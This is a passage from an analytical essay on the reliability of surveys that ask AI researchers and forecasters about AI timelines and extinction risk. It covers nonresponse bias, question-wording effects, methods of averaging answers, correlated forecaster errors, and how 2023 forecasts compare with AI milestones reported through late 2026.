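Some medians are even more sensitive to response bias. One version of ESPAI's extinction question asked about humans being unable to control future AI systems. Its median was 10%, but only 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If those people were about 4% more likely to reply than the others, the true median would be below 10%. Readers who see only the two medians, 5% and 10%, can't tell that much less bias could shift the second.

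A large minority of authors at these venues in 2022 very likely put the risk of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or higher, though it is uncertain whether the typical author did. Even if people who gave that answer replied twice as often as everyone else, they would be 41% of those invited, and if they replied three times as often, they would be 31%.

### Following up the people who did not answer

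In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) worried that researchers who thought human-level AI unlikely would ignore their questionnaire. A keynote speaker at one of the conferences they surveyed told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom picked 28 nonrespondents at random, 11 from that conference's participants and 17 from the list of most cited authors, and sent them personal emails pressing them to answer.

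Three of the 28 replied. The one from the conference expected human-level AI later than the original respondents' median but earlier than their mean, and the two highly cited authors expected it earlier than both. Müller and Bostrom found no support for their worry but admitted that the numbers were too small to judge confidently. A bigger problem is that the three who answered a personal appeal may have resembled the original respondents more than they resembled the 25 who still did not reply.

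Their idea was sound, and statisticians had worked out how to use it long before. In 1946 Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz, of the US Census Bureau, proposed sending out questionnaires by post, which was cheap, and then interviewing a random subsample of the people who hadn't returned them, which was expensive. The subsample stands in for all the nonrespondents:

> estimate = share who replied × respondents' average + share who did not × follow-up average

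They also showed how to choose the number of questionnaires and interviews so as to reach a given precision at the lowest cost.

To apply the method to ESPAI, the organisers would draw, say, 400 people at random from the 15,681 who had working addresses and didn't reply. If all 400 answered and 30% were concerned, compared with 40% of the original respondents, the estimate would be 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 30%, or 31.5%. Each of the 400 would represent about 39 nonrespondents, so chance would matter more than it did among the 2,778 original respondents, and the margin of error would be 0.85 × 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or 3.8 percentage points. The organisers would have an interval from about 28% to 35%, instead of worst-case bounds of 6% and 91%.

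Almost all of this gain depends on getting answers from the whole subsample. If only half of the 400 reply, and 30% of those are concerned, the half who do not reply represent 42.5% of everyone invited, and the bounds are 19% and 61%. If the follow-up does no better than Müller and Bostrom's, in which 11% replied, the views of about 76% of the invitees remain unknown. The organisers would then have put a lot of work into a second sample with the same weakness as the first.

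On the forum, lilly proposed raising the response rate by inviting a random 4,000 researchers from the start and paying $100 to each one who took part. Even if 30% accepted, this would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $139,000 needed to pay all 2,778 participants $50. Grace replied that she had tried offering $100 the year before and that, if anything, fewer people had responded. lilly doubted that the fall was statistically significant, but either way, the extra $50 evidently did not raise the response rate dramatically.

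Spending the same $139,000 on a small follow-up with 400 people would allow payments of almost $350 each. AI Impacts says it could still estimate the bias by paying some respondents much more than $50 and measuring the effect. But larger payments may not persuade the people who matter most here. Mitchell ignores emails from strangers, so a call from someone she knows might work better than a bigger gift card, and Dietterich objected to the questions.

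A very short questionnaire, with one question about timing and one about risk, would take both of them less effort. A shorter form might change people's answers, so the organisers would also need to give it to some of the willing respondents and compare only the answers given on that form.

ESPAI's organisers have already collected some of the data for a cheaper test. Before the main survey in 2023, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to a random 5% of their list, about 1,000 people, and nothing to another 5%. The paid group had a substantially higher response rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everybody. If the early replies from the two groups gave similar probabilities of disaster, that would suggest that people who need $50 to take part think much like those who do it for nothing. However, with around 150 replies in each group, a difference of less than about 11 percentage points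 in the share who are concerned could easily be due to chance. The test would also leave out researchers who won't reply however much they are offered.

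## How far do the answers depend on how the question is put?

Even if every author on ESPAI's 2023 list had replied, eliminating sampling error and nonresponse bias, the forecast for HLMI would still have depended on which version of the question the organisers sent. They would probably have reported an even chance of HLMI by about 2040 if they had asked everyone for a number of years, and by about 2057 if they had asked everyone for probabilities.

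Those dates come from an experiment within the real survey, whose organisers randomly assigned the wordings. Apart from the wording, the groups differed only by chance, so a gap between their answers that is too large for chance must come from the wording. Comparing two separate surveys isolates the effect less well, because they usually also differ in who answered and when.

### Years or probabilities

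Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled view would give the same forecast either way, but the combined forecast reached 50% after 17 years for those who named years and after 34 years for those who named probabilities.

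The gap is also visible in the unprocessed answers, which Adamczewski (2024) sets out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

| Asked for years until | Median answer | Asked for the chance within | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 10% chance | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| a 50% chance | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| a 90% chance | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

The same thing happened when the organisers asked about single occupations. Among people who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043 was 50%. Among people who named the year when that chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

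Answers in probabilities also implied later dates in 2016 and 2022. The published HLMI date of 2047 therefore depends partly on the organisers' decision to split the sample evenly between the two formats. If three quarters of the respondents had named years, the date would have been earlier. The fall in the forecast since 2022 depends less on format, because both editions used the same two. Even the answers in probabilities implied a wait of 34 years, which is shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

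Some changes of wording make no difference. When Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, they gave half the respondents an extra example of such research, about bias in AI systems, but this did not change the answers.

### Every task or every occupation

ESPAI's organisers asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task (HLMI) and others when machines would be able to do every occupation (FAOL). An occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. But in the 2023 survey, the forecast for FAOL was 2116, 69 years later than the forecast of 2047 for HLMI. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

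Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, because the organisers assigned the questions at random. But the two sets of questions differed in more than the words "task" and "occupation". Only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before giving a date for all occupations, the FAOL group gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated.

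How much could the instruction about disruption explain? When Adamczewski reran the original analysis, the FAOL forecast reached 20% only in 2051, so it was below 20% in 2047, when the HLMI forecast stood at 50%. If HLMI and FAOL were the same event and only the instruction separated the forecasts, then, roughly,

> chance of no disruption × 50% < 20%

The instruction is probably not the main cause. For it to be, respondents would have to expect, on average, a more than 60% chance of a disaster serious enough to derail science within 24 years, which is hard to believe.

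The questions about particular jobs seem a better explanation, since someone who has just searched for the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues suggested others in a preprint that Bouchard (2025) quotes in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*. Respondents might have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". They might also have estimated when employers would replace everyone, although the question was about when employers could. The organisers could test some of these explanations by giving part of the HLMI group the questions about jobs first, and part of the FAOL group the instruction about disruption.

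In a third approach, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Projecting that rate forward gave a median of 19 years, closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This doesn't settle which of those two forecasts is right, because reaching human level in one area is easier than reaching it in everything.

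Few readers learn that the gap exists. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found that six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

### A 5% chance and a 3% worry

ESPAI's median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. When O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk. The 5% is a typical respondent's probability estimate and the 3% is a share of respondents, so the findings don't contradict each other, though people sometimes treat them as alarming and reassuring answers to the same question.

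Here are 100 invented researchers who would produce both figures.

| Researchers | Chance they give to an extinction-level outcome | What worries them most |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1% | Criminals using AI |
| 27 | 5% | Lost jobs |
| 30 | 10% | Misinformation |
| 3 | 30% | Extinction |

If we line up the 100 researchers by the probability they gave, the 50th and 51st both say 5%, so the median is 5%. Three of the 100, or 3%, name extinction as their main worry. The answers of the 30 people in the third row are consistent, because a person can reasonably worry more about a harm they see every day, such as misinformation, than about a much worse one they consider unlikely.

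Neither figure limits what the other can be. The share naming extinction would still be 3% if the other 97 researchers all thought it impossible, and the median would still be 5% if the three who named it had worried most about privacy instead.

ESPAI provides some evidence that real researchers resemble the invented ones. Its organisers asked how much concern 11 possible harms deserved over the next 30 years. False information came first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with badly set goals came seventh in the survey's ordering. So a sample that gave a median probability of 5% to extinction-level outcomes still put misinformation ahead of runaway AI, much as O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents did.

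The 3% also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. They read 3,718 written replies and gave each up to three of 51 codes. With so many categories, even the most common worry, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6%. Karanam, who did most of the coding, gives the full list in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Existential risk accounted for 3.4%, alignment and control for 4.0%, advanced AI for 2.0% and disempowerment for 1.0%. Merging these four would give up to 10.4%, about the same as malicious use. The total would be lower if some replies had more than one of these codes. Many worries about control also have nothing to do with extinction. Merging the various kinds of misuse and overuse gives nearly 25%.

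O'Donovan and colleagues chose an open question because they think asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also think it limits answers to the organisers' idea of the risk and hides the uncertainty and variety normal in science. Karanam adds that the answers are valuable as a record of how the people closest to the technology see its risks now, not as predictions.

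Katja Grace defends the use of probabilities in AI Impacts' FAQ on the grounds that guessing is unavoidable. A government deciding whether to speed up a technology or regulate it already relies on a guess about how large the benefits and harms will be. She argues that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever has to decide. Her team had test respondents think aloud as they answered, to check whether they understood the questions.

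The complaint that differences of opinion are hidden applies better to headlines than to ESPAI itself, whose published results show wide disagreement on nearly everything. But O'Donovan and colleagues are right that people asked for a probability will give one even if they would never have raised the subject. Their own question has the opposite fault, because someone who is seriously worried about extinction but slightly more worried about war is counted only under war. Karanam's subtitle, "Our survey suggests not", therefore claims too much. The survey shows that extinction is seldom researchers' greatest worry, but they may still be concerned about it.

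### Percentages or odds

In ESPAI, answers about extinction changed only moderately with the wording. When asked how likely AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, 47% of respondents who answered put the chance at 10% or more. The share was 41% when the question specified the next 100 years, which makes sense because a shorter period leaves less time for disaster.

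The version about human inability to control AI had a median answer of 10%. Its answers should logically have been no higher than those to the broader question, because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a disaster. Instead the share was four points higher, at 51%, though with groups of 1,321 and 661 people that difference could be due to chance.

The effect was far larger among members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, surveyed them alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk. They were college graduates, largely from Britain and the United States, according to a summary that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute. Bouchard reports that their median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when they answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing the odds of some rare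 events.

The two medians differ by a factor of 750,000. One of the examples was a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and the lower median made the end of humanity 50 times less likely than that. Neither median is a reliable measure of what these people believed, because most of them had probably never estimated this risk before and based their answers on the numbers they were shown.

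Would AI researchers do the same? Commenting on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, a Forecasting Research Institute employee thought the tournament's participants were less susceptible, because most of the experts had already formed views and the superforecasters were more used to probabilities. Another commenter replied that the participants could be less susceptible and still be strongly affected, since even a drop of three or four orders of magnitude would transform the estimates.

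Grace doubts that the effect undermines ESPAI. She argues that someone whose real guess was one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave much higher figures, and they can't all have been trying to express tiny ones. She also points out that people who had thought more about AI's social impacts gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities.

Her argument works well against the idea that respondents rounded up a tiny number. It works less well for respondents who had no number in mind, saw a box for a percentage and chose 5% to mean "unlikely but possible". The comparison with more thoughtful respondents doesn't settle the question either, because people who worry about AI are more likely to think about it. ESPAI's organisers could test this directly by asking a random tenth of their respondents for odds instead of a percentage. They would need to vary the examples separately.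 The public survey changed the format and added examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

### A forecast of votes

Organisers can also misreport what they asked. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert on its LEAP panel saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, with AI writing prize-worthy novels and doing years of research in days or weeks. Bouchard pointed out that the panellists had been asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of the progress made, not how likely each outcome was.

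A forecast of a vote is not a probability. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, since the scenarios leave room for argument. The institute scores forecasts by their squared error, so her best answer is the weighted average:

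> 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

Her honest answer is 12 points higher than her probability. By the same reasoning, if every panellist expected those vote shares and answered in this way, an average answer of 23% would mean an average probability of about 5%. If they all misread the question and gave their own probability, the average probability would be 23%. The superforecaster David Mathers did misread it, and he was probably not alone, because the description of the scenarios ran to three and a half pages.

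By 2 December the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the votes, so the institute can score the forecasts. One of them, Ezra Karger, added that the error concerned one question and did not greatly affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted much of this, but suggested also asking panellists directly for their own probabilities. That seems better, because a forecast of how panellists will vote may not show what the forecaster thinks about AI.

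Bouchard also objected that even the "slow" scenario included a good deal of progress, such as robots that unload dishwashers in some homes. A panellist who expected less had no lower option and might take "slow" as a minimum. Connacher Murphy, a co-author of the report, replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. If so, panellists were reading the same description very differently.

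The Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI in another form in April and May 2026 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). This time, panellists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and then said when this would happen if it did. The experts' median probability was 80% and their median date was 2050, with a 75% chance by 2065. These dates are easy to misread because they assume that AGI arrives before 2100. An expert whose answers matched all these medians would give a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 50%) and a 60% chance by 2065 (0.8 × 75%), reaching an even chance in about 2057.

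### Turning answers into a date

Grace and colleagues calculated the ESPAI date of 2047 from thousands of responses, and no respondent gave that date directly. Each respondent gave three points, such as a 10% chance in five years, 50% in 20 and 90% in 50. The researchers drew a smooth curve through or near each person's points and then averaged the curves.

Adamczewski first tested the curves fitted to each respondent's three answers. The original analysis used the gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters and can pass exactly through two points but generally not three. The fit was extremely poor for more than 15% of respondents. One person had put the chance of an event within 150 years at 90%, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. However, the overall forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski switched to curves that passed through all three points.

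The method of averaging matters more. A simple average of the years is useless because a few people typed enormous numbers, which raised the average time until an even chance of FAOL to about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Grace and colleagues instead averaged everyone's probabilities for each calendar year, so no single person could have much effect. Adamczewski took the median probability for each year.

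The mean and the median give different results when opinion is lopsided. Suppose five people put the chance of full automation by some year at 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 100%. The mean is 33%, but the median is 5%. For a later year, they might say 10%, 80%, 95%, 100% and 100%, for a mean of 77% and a median of 95%. The median is lower than the mean for the earlier year and higher for the later one, so it makes the group look more certain about when the change will come. ESPAI's answers follow this pattern. For FAOL by 2080 or 2100, many respondents answer near 0% and many others near 100%, so almost nobody is close to the mean of about 50%.

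Adamczewski used the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement. There is a theoretical case for the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. It averages 1% and 10% to 3.2%, and 0.1% and 10% to 1.0%, whereas the ordinary mean is between 5% and 6% for both pairs. But a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%.

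He also pooled HLMI and FAOL with equal weight, treating them as two wordings of one question.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun gives 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116. He argues that readers will remember only one date whatever the organisers do, and that if given two, they will choose the one that suits them. He adds that Grace and colleagues already pool answers given in years with answers given in probabilities.

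That is a fair point, but the 2073 date depends on which wordings the organisers happened to include and on giving them equal weight, so it is not a neutral compromise. It also hides how a change of wording moved the date by decades. His other proposal, to show the spread of individual answers beside any summary, is easier to accept. For automation by 2048, the middle half of answers ranged from a 1% chance to a 60% chance, though some of that spread comes from the mixture of wordings rather than from disagreement between people.

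### People, wording or analysis?

When two surveys disagree, it helps to know how much each kind of difference between them has changed results in the past. ESPAI provides several measurements of these effects on the date by which respondents see an even chance of advanced AI.

| What changed | Kind of difference | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from Asia or from elsewhere | People | 11 years |
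| 2022 or 2023 edition | Mainly the date of the survey | 13 years |
| Naming years or naming probabilities | Wording | 17 years |
| HLMI alone, or pooled with FAOL using medians | Analysis | 26 years |
| HLMI or FAOL | Wording and surrounding questions | 69 years |

A gap of 10 or 20 years between two surveys' forecasts is therefore no evidence that their respondents disagree, unless the questions and the analysis were the same. The analysis is easier to check, because anyone with both sets of raw answers can process them in the same way. If a gap remains, an experiment that randomly assigned the two wordings can show how much of it comes from the wording. Only the rest can be attributed to differences between the respondents or to the time between the surveys.

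Surveys can also agree by accident. ESPAI's date for HLMI is 2047 and LEAP's for AGI is 2050, a gap of three years. LEAP's date assumes that AGI arrives this century, and without that assumption it is about 2057. LEAP's panellists named years, so the fair comparison is with the ESPAI respondents who did the same, whose unprocessed median was 20 years, or 2043. On that comparison, the gap is about 14 years.

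Several differences should have made LEAP's date earlier than ESPAI's. LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, requires success on only 90% of tasks and allows the machine to cost up to five times as much as a person. Its panellists also answered two and a half years later, after expectations elsewhere had moved earlier. Other differences should have made LEAP's date later. Its AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, most of the panel has to agree that it exists, and ESPAI's respondents could ignore disruptions to science. LEAP's mixture of economists, policy specialists and technical experts may also expect slower progress than people who publish machine-learning papers do. The institute could test this by asking a random half of its panel ESPAI's HLMI question, word for word.

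## If expert opinion is measured well, does it show what will happen?

Suppose that 10,000 townspeople visit the unstirred urn. Each reaches into the top layer, draws 400 balls, counts the black ones and puts the balls back. A pollster then asks all 10,000 what share of the urn is black, and they all answer honestly. The average answer is about 25%. This measures the town's beliefs perfectly, but it is 35 points below the urn's true share because everybody drew from the same 2,000 balls.

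Some people use surveys of AI researchers to learn what the field thinks, and others use them as evidence about what AI will do. A representative sample, a high response rate and careful wording all help to establish what the field thinks. Treating the answers as evidence about AI also requires some reason to believe that the forecasts are accurate, either individually or when averaged.

### How 2,778 opinions can be worth five

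ESPAI's respondents disagreed so widely that most of them must be far from the truth, but their average forecast could still be fairly accurate. Grace and colleagues point out that averaging many noisy guesses has worked fairly well in other contexts. Some people guess too early and others too late, so their errors cancel. Averaging works less well when people tend to make the same mistakes.

Call the difference between a person's forecast and the truth that person's error. Suppose that over many similar questions, each person's errors average zero and have variance s², and that any two people's errors have a correlation of r. In the average of n people's forecasts, each person contributes s², and each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs contributes rs². The variance of the average's error is therefore

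> (1/n²) × [ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] = s²(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

If r is zero, the variance is s²/n, and 2,778 people are far better than five. If r is 0.2, the variance for 2,778 people is 0.2003s², which is no better than the 0.2s² for five people with unrelated errors. The table gives the equivalent number of independent people for other cases.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 2,778 people |
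|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The equivalent number can't exceed 1/r, however many people answer. The 0.2 is only an illustration. To measure r for long-range AI forecasts, someone would need many such forecasts whose outcomes were already known.

Suppose a typical researcher's date for some event is off by 20 years, and the correlation between researchers' errors, r, is 0.2. That error has a part that everyone shares, typically 8.9 years, and a part specific to the individual, typically 17.9 years. Averaging 2,778 answers shrinks the individual part to about four months but leaves the shared part at 8.9 years. Only the individual part shows up in a survey, as disagreement between respondents, so a narrow confidence band around the average is not evidence that the shared error is small.

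AI researchers have several likely sources of shared error. They learn from the same courses and papers, so they may all overrate the same obstacles. They also follow the same news. The combined date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between two surveys 14 months apart, and ChatGPT was released between them. They may have been right to react, but if they misread the news, many of them made the same mistake. Their incentives also overlap, since careers and grants in AI depend on the belief that progress will continue.

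A survey can introduce an error that its respondents share, and adding more respondents who are given the same information won't correct it. In a 2025 survey by AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, 421 people forecast the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of that year. According to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, the organisers gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion a year, based on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. By December 2024 the three companies' total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. The old starting figure explains only part of the gap, because many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion.

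A few people who make different mistakes can therefore improve a forecast more than many people who make the same ones. For example, adding ten economists might help more than adding another thousand machine-learning researchers. This is a better argument for LEAP's mixed panel than any claim that the panel represents experts in general.

### The dates from 2023 and the position in December 2026

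ESPAI's more specific forecasts can be checked against what happened. In October 2023 its organisers asked when each of 39 tasks would be "feasible", meaning that a leading, well-funded lab could do it in less than a year if it wanted to. For five of these tasks, the table shows the date by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of feasibility, as Grace and colleagues reported, and my reading of where each task stood three years later.

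| Task, with the survey's wording shortened | Even chance by | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that handles payments, without more input from humans | 2028 at the latest | Very probably feasible |
| Download and fine-tune an open-source language model, without more input from humans | 2028 at the latest | Very probably feasible |
| Study a given question in machine learning and write a paper fit for a leading conference, without more input from humans | 2042 | Unclear |
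| Routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top journals, including generating the theorems | 2045 | Many such theorems proved, but mostly on questions that people had posed |
| Solve a long-unsolved mathematical problem from a list, without more input from humans | 2050 | Problem solved, but with human guidance |

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The next day the community behind Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, certified the proof as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). The hypothesis is one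 of the Millennium Prize problems, which the survey's question names as examples, and the proof came 24 years before the date the survey gave.

However, the proof does not meet the milestone as written, because it had input from a human. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Respondents might have given an earlier date if the question had allowed human guidance.

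But the survey asked what was feasible, and a task can be feasible up to a year before anyone does it. It seems very likely that at least one leading lab could, within a year, build a system that solves one problem from a long list without guidance. If so, the milestone has been reached more than two decades ahead of the forecast.

The milestone about publishable theorems raises a different problem, because the AI must also generate the theorems. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. If AI produced most of those results, that satisfies "routinely", but people had posed these problems long before. The exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work grows as the matrices get larger, is a partial exception. OpenAI released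 an AI-generated proof that it is exactly 9/4, according to Andreas Maier in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026). People supplied the question, but many researchers had expected the answer to be 2.

The evidence on the machine-learning paper milestone is mixed. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Epoch AI (November 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. Conference reviewers may be easier to satisfy than Epoch, so these results do not show that the milestone is out of reach.

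The forecasts for the two tasks expected by 2028, building a simple payment site and fine-tuning a language model, look likely to be right. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models succeed half the time at some tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. A simple payment site would probably take them about that long. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, is a closer match for the fine-tuning task because it includes fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. Epoch AI gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 1.13, where 1 is the human expert baseline. That score covers only five of the problems, and each comes with starting code, whereas in the survey the AI would get only a one-sentence description.

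The researchers may not have misjudged mathematics by much, because a 50% chance by 2050 leaves room for an earlier result. If the chance were the same every year and the total reached 50% after 27 years, the total over the first three would be about 7%. Events with a 7% chance do happen, and because the two mathematical milestones rest on the same advances, reaching both early is little more surprising than reaching one.

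The order of the forecasts is harder to defend. Grace and colleagues note that respondents expected AI to write a best-selling novel 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. If AI could do that mathematics by 2026, a 20-year gap would mean that it could already write a best-seller in 2006.

### Scoring whole lists of forecasts

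Judging forecasters by forecasts about the Riemann hypothesis also relies on a biased sample, because people remember the forecasts that went spectacularly wrong. A fair test has to score every forecast on a list, including the dull ones.

In February 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked researchers' forecasts for 32 tasks from the 2016 edition of ESPAI. It estimated that the researchers had expected about nine of the tasks to be feasible by then, and judged that ten were. It also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers' median forecasts scored 0.21. They would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to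 happen 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so they had the overall pace about right.

They seem to have been less good at telling which tasks would come first. Someone who gave every task the same chance, 9 in 32 or 28%, would have scored

> (10/32) × 0.72² + (22/32) × 0.28² ≈ 0.22

which is almost as good. (The scoring method rounded many of the researchers' probabilities down, so they may deserve a somewhat better score.)

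With so few tasks, the result also depends on who decides what counts as success. After readers challenged some of the verdicts, the post's author changed those on playing StarCraft and explaining moves in computer games, which worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21. One commenter suspected that the researchers had mostly been lucky. In the 2022 edition, they had put several milestones about five years away, but the commenter thought ChatGPT had reached them within months.

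The 2022 tournament on existential risk covered more subjects. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers by mid-2025, including questions about nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall. Both substantially outperformed educated members of the public, according to the institute, so expertise or forecasting skill helped.

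But both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology. Averaging their forecasts would not have removed these errors, because both groups erred in the same direction despite their different training and habits of reasoning.

LEAP's experts also underestimated AI. In late 2025 they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* gives their median forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 figure about five years early.

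The experts' error was real, but smaller than it sounds. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and a score of 14% would have meant about two. Earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. On so short a test, about three more solved problems were enough to make a forecast badly wrong that would otherwise have been accurate. Some panellists had also been more bullish all along, and a quarter of LEAP's superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

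AI Digest's 421 forecasters did better on benchmarks. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| What they forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
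| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Most of the benchmark forecasts were close, and one was too high. The forecasts about AI's effects outside the laboratory were worse, and Epoch suggests this is because the forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from. The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during the year, which it did.

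As a sample of AI researchers, these people would be hopeless. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Yet on FrontierMath they were within a percentage point. A survey can therefore forecast well without representing anybody, just as the townspeople's survey represented the town perfectly and got the urn wrong. (People who read a newsletter about AI presumably watch benchmark scores closely, which would help with a forecast one year ahead.)

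Forecasters have underestimated AI often enough since 2022 that the dates forecast in 2023 for purely intellectual tasks are probably too late, but this does not justify moving every date earlier. The 2016 forecasts needed no such correction when Rethink Priorities scored them, and the forecast for software faults was too high. Benchmarks in mathematics and coding are also weak evidence about physical work, which HLMI includes.

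### From next year's benchmarks to human extinction

A poor record over three years is a reason to distrust the same people's forecasts for 2047, at least on the same subject, but a good record is weaker evidence in their favour. Forecasting next year's benchmark scores requires knowing the current scores and how fast they are rising, whereas forecasting the effects of machines that outperform people at everything requires judging how institutions will respond and whether anyone can control such machines, which can't be done by extending a trend. Rethink Priorities mentions some evidence that forecasting skill carries over from one topic to another, but found none on whether it carries over from short-range questions to long-range ones.

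People with opposite views of the distant future can also have the same short-term record. Among AI Digest's forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. As Epoch AI explains, two people may agree on how quickly benchmark scores will rise but disagree about how much a high score matters for real work. If the scores rise as both expected, neither has a reason to change their mind.

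In the tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were similarly accurate on the 38 resolved questions, so their record gives little reason to prefer the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 over the AI experts' 3%.

Extinction raises a further problem, because even the outcome would hardly settle who was right. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction this century at 5% and another at 0.4%, and a reader considers them equally credible. If humanity survives, the reader's confidence in the lower figure should rise only to

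> 0.996 / (0.996 + 0.95) ≈ 51%

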